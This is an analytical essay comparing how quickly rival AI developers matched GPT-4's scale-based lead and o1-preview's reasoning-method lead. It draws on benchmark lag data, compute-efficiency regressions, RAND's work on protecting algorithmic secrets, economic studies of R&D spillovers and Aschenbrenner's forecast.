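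| Rival | Months to match GPT-4 | Months to match o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.7 (Claude 3 Opus) | 5.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Google | 14.4 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 4.3 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 13.8 (V2, 0.3 points short) | 4.3 (R1) |
| Meta | 16.3 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 18.8 (Muse Spark) |

Three of the four companies were two to three times as fast with o1-preview. The number of rivals grew between the two leads, and comparing each company with itself removes the effect of that growth. More rivals shorten the average wait for the first match even if none of them gets faster. For example, if each rival takes 12 months on average, with the times independent and exponentially distributed, the first match takes an average of six months with two rivals and two months with six.

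Other conditions also changed between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of o1 in September 2024. By then, all four companies had more chips and strong base models to which they could add reasoning training. DeepSeek did not exist when GPT-4 came out. If OpenAI had discovered reasoning training in early 2023 and applied it to GPT-4, its rivals would have needed both the method and a comparable base model. Their quick response to o1 therefore depended partly on the slow and expensive catching up they had done before it.

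Meta had enough compute but still took longer to match the method lead than the scale lead. Its Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, nearly seven months after o1-preview, and scored only 132.7. No Meta model in the data passed o1-preview until Muse Spark, a year after Maverick. The method had spread to five other companies within six months, including some with fewer chips than Meta.

These figures are imprecise. The 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 129.7 to 139.7. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated in October 2024, scored 134.1 without reasoning training, which is within that interval, so Anthropic may have matched o1-preview on general capability after six weeks. o1-preview's clear lead was in mathematics and science, and a broad index understates that lead.

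### Do all lags get shorter with time?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that they do, at least for open-weight models. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling (2022–2024), reasoning (2024–2025) and agentic work (since 2025). They use different tests for each era. The first era's tests were school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and a harder version of MMLU. The second era's included the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very specialised academic questions.

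They call Llama 2 70B the first open model to approach the frontier. On their composite scale, where 100 stands for the best results of the era, it scored 39.9, which was 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. At the start of the reasoning era, the gap was only 12.1 points. The table shows how long each era's first gap lasted. The 17 months start in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The last column divides each lag by the average time between the leading companies' releases in that era.

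| Era | First closed model | Open-weight match, with its score | Lag | Time between releases | Lag in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (86) | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 version (78) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3) | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each era. If that holds regardless of the source of the lead, open-weight developers would have closed o1-preview's lead in about 8.5 months even if it had come from a larger training run. The o1 case would then be weak evidence about whether rivals close leads from new methods faster.

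Two ratios are weak evidence for a law, and both depend on which models are compared. By December 2023, the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B had slightly passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI, 118.2 to 117.2. Counting Mixtral shortens the first lag from 17 months to about nine, which nearly eliminates the halving between the first two eras. Cloutier and colleagues tested only selected models and say that choosing the best open and closed model at each date is subjective.

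The latest era has a similar problem. If the lag is measured from the release of GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 passed, it is six months, less than a third shorter than the earlier 8.5 months. But on Epoch AI's ECI, a broader measure, GLM-5.2 was still a point behind GPT-5.2 at that time, so the lag lasted seven months, until Kimi K3 came out.

The lags may also be shorter because leading companies now release models more often and in smaller steps, and a small step takes less time to match. The last column of the table shows that open-weight developers have stayed between two and three releases behind throughout, so by this count they have not become faster relative to the leaders.

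Mythos Preview also allows a rough check on the halving rule. If the rule is extended from November 2025 to April 2026, it predicts that open-weight developers would have matched Mythos Preview in about four months, in August. They had not done so by the start of December. Restricted access to the model and tighter limits on chips could have held them back, so this is only one piece of evidence that the source of a lead still matters and that a general speed-up doesn't explain everything.

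### Why one count gives 4.3 months and another 8.5

Both figures measure how long open-weight developers took to match o1-preview. The shorter one ends with the first version of DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and the longer one ends with the updated version on 28 May.

The January version of R1 beat o1-preview by 35 points on the AIME, so its 12-point deficit in Cloutier and colleagues' composite presumably came from other tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar result on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on that benchmark, while R1 came out four months after o1-preview but did not fully catch up with it.

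The 8.5 months may be closer to the time needed to match the full o1. On the ECI, the January R1 scored 139.3, clearly above o1-preview's 135.2 but below o1's 142.3. The May version scored 141.7, within a point of o1. If the composite was in effect measuring o1's level, the lag is 8.5 months from the day OpenAI first showed o1's scores and about five months from the day it began selling o1 to developers. Both figures are shorter than the 14 to 16 months for GPT-4.

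### Counts that find a growing gap

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks shows a different trend. The analysts set score thresholds about every 5% on each benchmark, then measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. They dated each of the roughly 110 lags to the open model's release, so the gap is backward-looking.

The lags were shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and have grown since. By 2026, open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. Followers would show this difference if they trained their models on tasks like those in public tests.

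The low point in January 2025 counts the R1 case several times, so it is not independent evidence that methods spread fast. o1-preview had raised the best scores on many benchmarks only 4.3 months earlier, and R1 then crossed many of the same thresholds at once. The count does show that rivals matched o1-preview unusually fast, and that open developers have not kept up that pace as companies spend more compute on reasoning training.

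The private figures may be somewhat too high. To protect their questions, testers often run open models through other companies' servers, and small faults on those servers can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which may have raised its results on one of the private tests. Few benchmarks include every relevant model, so the analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which lags to keep, then overruled it in some cases.

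Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones on the ECI by an average of three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. The six-month figure is more consistent with the 8-point gap, which is about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

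Epoch AI thinks even these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers keep some of their best models unreleased. On narrower tests, its *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, both from autumn 2026.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) suggests the opposite. On Artificial Analysis's index, open models' lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier, on that index. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 3.5 points below GPT-5.4. The first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's ECI score was Gemini 3 Pro, released 6.9 months earlier, so the lag was about twice as long as on Artificial Analysis's index.

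yaroslavvb applied a 2026 version of the index to every model, including those from 2023, for which most of its tests are far too hard. The early lags are therefore noisy. The recent ones depend on the index's heavy weighting of agent tasks and coding.

Estimates that the lag is shrinking rely mostly on public tests of skills that open developers have prioritized. On broader and more private tests, the lag is steady or growing. So there is no good evidence of a general acceleration large enough to explain the difference between GPT-4 and o1-preview.

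### How long models stay on top

Another measure of a lead is how long a model held the highest ECI score. GPT-4 held it for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The second-longest stay was o1's, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

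The lead o1 gained from a new method was unusually long for its period. It lasted three months, about twice the median, and no model released since GPT-4 has led for longer. GPT-4's lead, which came from scale, lasted about four times as long as o1's, but it began in an earlier period, so comparing only these two can mislead.

A model's time at the top can also be shorter than the time rivals take to catch up, because its developer can replace it with a better model. Google ended o1's time at the top, so the two periods were the same in that case. In many other cases, a company replaced its own model and kept its lead. Frequent changes in the top model also reflect smaller improvements. The Decoder points out that GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, and that most later models took first place by smaller margins.

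### How much of performance comes from compute?

Lags measure how quickly rivals closed a lead, but not how much of the lead came from scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to estimate that with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the 57-subject test. They fitted this equation:

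$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s score after a correction for guessing, and the left side is its log odds of a right answer. On the right side, $c_i$ is training compute, $\delta_t$ is the progress all developers shared by period $t$, $\nu_j$ is developer $j$'s advantage, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder for model $i$.

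The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by $\beta_c$ converts it into powers of ten of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, so the same score needed $10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$ times less compute by the end.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance. Developer effects explain 14 to 18% in the main samples, which Mertens and colleagues take as strong evidence of proprietary methods. Compute matters much more at the frontier, where they attribute to it 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute.

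The frontier result depends on two models and on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute that is probably far too high. Mertens and colleagues use $10^{27.6}$ FLOP. Karpathy's rough figure for pretraining is ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or a nineteenth of their estimate. With the lower figure and the same $\beta_c$, compute contributes 1.9 to the total rise of 2.5 in log-odds, rather than 2.9. Compute would still explain most of the improvement, but its contribution would no longer exceed the total rise.

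DeepSeek-V3 is a more serious problem, because it is the kind of follower whose methods are at issue. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, while Epoch AI gives $3.4 \times 10^{24}$, about 18 times less. The higher figure follows from $6ND$ if $N$ includes all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of only the 37 billion it uses for each token. By Epoch AI's figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With the same $\beta_c$, compute then accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds between the two models, or little more than a quarter. This calculation is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change $\beta_c$, but it shows how much can depend on how compute is counted.

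The data also leave out the main method lead of the period. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because the compute estimate $6ND$ covers neither reinforcement learning nor the compute a model uses while reasoning. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. On a mathematics test, the estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5 times to 11 times.

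The estimates for individual developers don't establish who had better methods either. Microsoft's models are estimated to be 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times, but Microsoft's were mostly small models. The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The equation also can't measure how fast a method spreads. It gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole two and a half years and divides time into three periods of nine to twelve months. If rivals copied a new method within four months, most of its benefit would appear as shared progress. The 7.5-fold figure is therefore compatible with fast copying, and a small developer effect at the frontier could mean that new methods spread quickly rather than that they mattered little.

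### Why copying does not replace ten times the compute

Epoch AI asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying their methods, and concludes that they probably can't. The argument is partly arithmetic. If the leader has ten times the compute and its methods are $e_L$ times as efficient as some baseline, while the follower's are $e_F$ times as efficient, the leader's advantage in effective compute is

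$$\frac{10\,e_L}{e_F}$$

If the follower copies the leader's methods perfectly, $e_L$ equals $e_F$ and the leader still has a tenfold advantage. To close the gap, the follower would need methods ten times as good as the leader's.

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect that. Leaders can copy from followers too, especially from open models. Leaders can also afford more experiments, they pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, and some methods save more compute in larger runs. Even a developer that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the research themselves, despite copying.

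R1 is a counterexample, since DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics with about a tenth of the compute when reasoning training still took little compute. Epoch AI does not rule out that another breakthrough of that size could let a follower compete at the frontier.

Later models fit the argument better. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Better methods let DeepSeek's V4-Pro reach 149.7 in Epoch AI's data with about a seventh of that compute, but it came out eight and a half months later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3.

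Rivals can therefore catch up with a new method quickly and still remain behind in capability. They matched o1-preview in about four months, but o1 was already out by then, and open-weight developers took another six months to match o1's score.

### What the hidden dates could change

The comparison also depends on when the leaders had their models. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 lagged it by 14 months, or by about 21 if counted from the end of GPT-4's training. DeepSeek's lag behind o1-preview rises from 4.3 months to 14 if counted from the Reuters report on Q\* in November 2023.

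Measured from release dates, the Chinese developers' lag was 3.3 times as long for GPT-4 as for o1-preview. Measured from the earlier dates, it was 1.5 times as long. The second comparison overstates the lag for o1, the new-method case, relative to GPT-4, because it counts from a point during research for o1 but from a finished model for GPT-4. The true ratio is probably between the two, so unknown dates could make the difference much smaller but are unlikely to reverse it.

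Longer safety testing has not obviously distorted the recent lags. Cloutier and colleagues considered whether closed developers now hold their models back longer, which would make open models appear to catch up faster. If Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5 to the public, about half of GPT-4's 218-day delay.

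## Why new methods spread quickly

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but five rivals still released reasoning models within six months. There are several explanations for this speed, most of them compatible, and too few cases to measure how much each contributed.

### A new method is cheap at first

The explanation that best fits o1 builds on Amodei's distinction between scaling up a method, shifting the curve and starting a new paradigm. In January 2025 he guessed that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. Companies spend these savings on smarter models, so total spending rises even as each level of capability gets cheaper.

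The early gains from a new paradigm cost little. For reasoning models, raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million already brought large gains, and almost any serious AI company can afford the extra $0.9 million. Each further tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before, and Amodei wrote that companies were already working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

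His round numbers for scaling, 20 percentage points on a coding test for every tenfold increase in spending, show what happens next. Suppose a leader spends $S_L$ and a rival using exactly the same method spends $S_F$. The leader's advantage in points is

$$20 \log_{10}\frac{S_L}{S_F}$$

The table applies this to a rival that can afford at most $10 million.

| Leader's spending | Cost of the latest tenfold step | Rival's spending | Leader's advantage |
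|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.9 million | $1 million | none |
| $10 million | $9 million | $10 million | none |
| $100 million | $90 million | $10 million | 20 points |
| $1 billion | $900 million | $10 million | 40 points |

The rival knows the whole method in every row, but knowing it is enough only in the first two. Amodei called the early period, when several companies could make good reasoning models, a "crossover point" and predicted it would end rapidly.

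Rivals also improve. If cheaper methods and a growing budget together multiply what a rival can buy by $h$ each year, and the leader spends $k$ times as much as the rival, the rival reaches the leader's present level after $\log k / \log h$ years. With a tenfold difference in spending and costs falling fourfold a year, that takes 20 months. If the rival also triples its budget every year, it takes 11 months. Higher spending should therefore lengthen the lag, but it does not permanently prevent the rival from reaching the leader's present level.

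### Was Amodei's prediction right?

He was right that spending would rise. The reasoning stage of R1's training cost DeepSeek $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI reportedly used a cluster of 100,000 newer chips for GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning. At the same rent, which is probably too low for those chips, running that cluster for about an hour and a half would cost as much as R1's entire reasoning stage.

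Amodei seems to have been wrong about how soon this would shut rivals out. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all went on to release reasoning models better than R1. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that Chinese companies had not fallen far behind in capability since the first reasoning models. It tentatively attributed this to their overall compute not having fallen much further behind either, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Amodei's argument allows for this, because it implies that followers fall behind only if their spending grows more slowly than the leaders'.

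The evidence since then is more favourable to him. No open-weight developer had matched Claude Mythos Preview by the start of December 2026, after nearly eight months. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had already said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. But Mythos Preview probably also came from a larger pretraining run, so its lead doesn't show that reinforcement learning in particular has become too expensive for others to copy.

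Low cost only partly explains why new methods spread quickly. R1 was cheap to make only for a company that already had V3, which Amodei considers the real innovation of the two. He cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and guesses that this was a half to a third of what the major American companies had. The new method was affordable to companies that had already paid for the chips and a base model. Even a company that can afford to match a competitor may not do so quickly. Google took about 18 months to finish a model better than GPT-3.

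### A demonstration removes much of the risk

On 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". He added that it is extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* describes the post as an apparent dig at DeepSeek and other competitors.

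Suppose a method costs $10 million to try and a company gives it a one in ten chance of working. The company would have to spend an average of $100 million for each success, and many companies would rather put their chips and researchers into something safer. If a rival then announces that the method works, the company might raise its estimate to one in two, which lowers the expected cost of a success to $20 million. The company still doesn't know how to make the method work, but it now has a reason to continue after its first attempts fail.

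Epoch AI compares the spread of new methods to the four-minute mile: once one company has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put effort into it. This comparison may overstate the importance of the example. John Landy ran a mile in under four minutes within seven weeks of Roger Bannister, but he had already been running miles in about 4:02 for more than a year, so he may have needed a good day more than Bannister's example. Similarly, a company that follows a breakthrough within weeks was probably already working on something similar.

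Rivals also learned from OpenAI's graphs that the method was worth scaling up. But people who know that a method works can still guess wrong about how it works, as the Shanghai group did when it tried to reconstruct o1 with search trees and step-by-step rewards.

Altman had an obvious interest in presenting his rivals as imitators, and his remark doesn't fit V3 well, because much of what was new in V3 was DeepSeek's own engineering. The remark fits R1 better, and International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI?* quoted it alongside the news of R1, but Altman had posted it more than three weeks before R1 came out.

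### Ideas are small and hard to guard

A model's weights are files that a company can lock up on a few servers, but the methods behind the model are spread across code, documents, slides and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines how a company could protect those methods. It covers any technique or know-how that makes AI systems materially better, from the design of the network to tricks for running a finished model.

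They list four properties that determine how hard a method is to protect:

- **Size.** A person can remember a few lines of pseudocode but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** Some methods can stay within a small team, while others are useless unless many engineers know them.
- **Location.** A method may be in a document, in source code or only in somebody's memory, and each calls for a different kind of theft.
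- **Observability.** Outsiders can notice some methods by using the product. The study's example is the concept of reasoning models. A subtle training trick may leave no trace at all.

The most valuable methods are not always the easiest to keep secret. The attention mechanism central to the transformer was one of the most important ideas in the field, and it can be explained briefly enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

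The study drew on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged which attacks would be feasible for five classes of attacker, from one person with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. The resulting list has 44 ways to obtain a company's methods, 38 of which RAND had already identified in a 2024 study of how to protect model weights. The six new ones include getting information from former employees, drawing it out of staff in conversation, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen.

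The workshop participants considered human intelligence, or spying through people, the greatest threat. This includes bribery and planted job candidates, but the study also warns about staff who accidentally reveal information at conferences or among friends. Even the weakest class of attacker could use some routes, such as former employees and carelessly exposed passwords.

These are judgements about what could leak, and the workshop did not trace how any particular method got from one company to another. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as a speciality. The others mostly worked in security, where people normally assume that somebody is trying to break in. A rival that steals a method also needs the compute, data and engineers to use it.

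### What strict secrecy would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, one for each class of attacker. The first two are ordinary good practice and cost little. At the third level, a company divides its research into compartments, monitors staff for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices from research work. The fourth adds rooms shielded against radio signals, exit searches, limits on foreign travel, and a duty to report certain relationships.

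The strictest level would change what kind of place a laboratory is:

- Researchers would work only at approved sites, on networks with no connection to the outside.
- They would need something like a government security clearance.
- Nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments could work in another.
- The company would restrict their travel and might house them on site.
- Each compartment would have its own suppliers, in case a foreign state had compromised one of them.

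Building such facilities could take years and might need a government's help. Even then, the study claims only that this level could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Compartments are particularly awkward for AI research because researchers often have to combine ideas from different parts of a project. The experts broadly agreed that the strict levels were necessary against strong attackers and very burdensome, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth it. If strict secrecy slowed a laboratory's research by a quarter, the laboratory would lose about three months of progress every year. That is most of the 4.3 months by which o1-preview preceded R1.

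### Rivals were already close

Rival labs may not have needed much leaked information to reproduce o1. Most of the ideas behind it were published before its release, and OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had found some of the core ones independently. Amodei wrote that American companies would likewise soon match V3's cost savings without needing to copy DeepSeek, because they were following the same trend.

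Independent discovery is more likely if a method takes few chips to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many chips it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware. The table gives four examples. For comparison, an NVIDIA H100 chip can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

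| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | splits text into tokens | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | relates all the tokens in a text to one another | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | divides the memory needed for training among many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
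| FlashAttention, 2022 | computes attention with less traffic to and from memory | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |

The transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 working at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over a day. ZeRO needed a lot of hardware but hardly any computation, because its inventors only had to run it briefly to see that it worked. A quarter of the innovations, including ZeRO, needed negligible compute.

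Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could still have developed about half of the 36 methods. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably leave rival countries with enough chips for this kind of research.

The compute that new methods require is rising, though. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the requirement grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, by 2028 a typical innovation will need $10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly a third of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The leading companies would still have far more hardware than that, but a university group would not.

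Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models. He also left out post-training and the methods of closed developers, including the one behind o1. So his figures show that many people had enough compute to find the methods he studied, but not that many would have thought of them.

Epoch AI raises the related objection that, even if the big ideas did not need much compute, most of them came from companies that had plenty. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. One way to reconcile this with Barnett's figures is that a small experiment is enough to find an idea, but companies rely on the idea only after a large experiment. Once the leader has publicly run the large experiment, other companies may need to run only the small one.

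### People change jobs

Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have headquarters there, so a researcher can generally leave one of them and start at another right away.

Trade-secret law still applies after an engineer changes employers, but it works best against people who copy files. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017 over files that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left. The companies settled in 2018, and in 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying documents about the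 chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The copying left a record in both cases, but an engineer who remembers that step-by-step rewards wasted six months saves the new employer that time without leaving a record.

It is hard to measure how much hiring helps methods spread, because the public can see that a researcher changed companies but not which methods they brought with them. Epoch AI points out that researchers move from companies with less compute to those with more, as well as the reverse, so the leaders also gain.

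Hiring from American laboratories is a poor explanation for how new methods reached DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point. Those 49 had been at 65 institutions between them, many of them universities, and most had spent just one year in the United States.

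The American share may be lower still, because OpenAlex, the catalogue of research papers that supplied the data, may have confused some of DeepSeek's authors with other people of the same name. The current American affiliations it lists for them include a children's hospital and a drug company. Publications are also a poor guide to informal contact, since two former classmates can talk about reinforcement learning without either changing jobs.

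Engineers have long asked each other for technical help. Von Hippel (1988) observed in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how an engineer needs is too specialised for anyone to have published. The engineer can develop it, which is slow and expensive, or ask someone who already has it. The people most likely to have it are engineers at competing firms that make similar products.

### How fast secrets leaked in other industries

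Long before language models, secret knowledge often gave firms only a short lead. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about their work. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Reasoning models spread at a fairly ordinary speed for an industrial secret, if the count starts from the Reuters report on Q\*, 14 months before R1. DeepSeek's 4.3 months use a different starting point from Mansfield's figures, since they begin when OpenAI showed o1-preview to the world. They look very fast by comparison, especially since they include building the model, while Mansfield measured only when rivals got the information.

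*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds much longer delays. The most common lag before one firm cited another was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags should be longer than Mansfield's, because a citation appears only after someone has used an idea and published the result. The difference between science and technology is more relevant here, because scientists publish to get credit for being first, as AI companies did until a few years ago and DeepSeek still did with R1.

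Economists have also measured how much firms gain from one another's research. A firm's spillover is the benefit it gets from research that others paid for. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), used data on American companies to estimate it. For each firm $i$ they added up the research of all the others, giving more weight to those with similar technology:

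$$\text{spillover pool}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \omega_{ij}\, G_j$$

Here $G_j$ is firm $j$'s accumulated research spending, and $\omega_{ij}$ measures how similar the two firms' patents are. A second pool is based on how much the firms' products overlap, because a competitor's research can also take away customers. The gain from shared knowledge outweighed the loss to competition, and the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

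That is strong evidence that spillovers are large on average, but they may still be too small to erase a lead. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. If the same relation held for much larger changes, the firm would be 1.6 to 2 times as valuable if the others spent ten times as much on research. Market value isn't capability, and the extrapolation is too large to trust, but the estimate gives some reason to doubt that a follower can catch up through spillovers alone.

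### Which explanations also apply to larger training runs

A demonstration also helps rivals match a larger training run. Ben Cottier's best guess is that news of GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by about six months. The effect may be smaller for scale than for new methods, since scaling laws already give developers some idea of what a larger run will achieve.

Rivals can also already be close behind when a new model is announced. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview because it had been preparing a larger model of its own.

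Leaks and job changes also help rivals carry out larger training runs, because few people know how to use tens of thousands of chips efficiently. The documents Ding stole were about this kind of engineering. NVIDIA also published much of what rivals needed to train a model of GPT-3's size.

Record training runs lack the low initial cost of new methods. They are expensive for the leader, and rivals must pay a similar price or wait for better chips and methods to lower it, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Even if OpenAI had published everything about GPT-4 on the day of its release, a rival would still have needed many thousands of chips to repeat the run, whereas DeepSeek did R1's reinforcement learning on 512 chips it already had.

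Knowledge therefore leaks in both cases, but it is most of what a rival needs to catch up when the lead comes from a new method, and only a small part when the lead comes from scale. I think this difference in the cost of catching up explains more of the contrast between o1 and GPT-4 than anything special about how ideas spread. The protein models fit this explanation too, since a university laboratory could afford to train RoseTTAFold with little more than an outline of AlphaFold 2 to work from.

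Meta's record fits poorly with the claim that new methods spread quickly. The company had the chips and could read DeepSeek's published paper, but it took longer to match o1-preview than it had taken to match GPT-4.

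## When a new method could give a lasting lead

Rivals matched o1-preview within months, but they may not copy every new method that quickly. A company might guard a method better than OpenAI did, or find one that works well only with more compute than its rivals have. It might also use AI systems to find new methods faster than anyone can copy them.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, three months before o1 came out, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that new methods could give a lasting lead. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that a few American companies would soon be far ahead, with "a moat worth 10x, 100x, or more" in compute, unless they let their secrets leak.

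He estimated that better methods were making compute about 3.2 times more efficient each year. Two years of progress that rivals could not see would therefore be worth ten times the compute, and four years a hundred times. Companies had published most of their methods until about 2022, which in his view explained why open models were fairly good. By 2024 the leading companies had stopped publishing, and nearly all important progress was happening inside them. He also expected pretraining to run short of text. A rival without the next paradigm would then be stuck, however many chips it had.

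Aschenbrenner thought companies could keep such secrets if they tried, because probably only dozens of people at each one need to know how a breakthrough works in detail. He argued that trading firms keep theirs, even though an hour's conversation could give away what makes them profitable. But unlike a trading firm, an AI company sells the public access to the model that its methods produced.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite would work in a nuclear chain reaction and reluctantly kept the result secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. He argues that secrecy worked because the Germans had nothing to check Bothe's result against. The Shanghai group that guessed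 wrong about o1 was in a better position, because anyone could use o1-preview and see that some version of the idea worked.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to judge because he expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. Competitors catching up quickly is therefore not enough to refute it. But DeepSeek seems to have rediscovered most of o1's method, partly from published ideas, and better security at OpenAI would not have prevented that.

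Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall far behind. *Situational Awareness* (Edison, 2026), a scorecard written partly with AI, counts this as his clearest wrong prediction. Open-weight developers did take much longer to match Claude Mythos Preview, but that model's lead probably came mostly from a larger training run. Aschenbrenner had expected breakthroughs in method to matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large.

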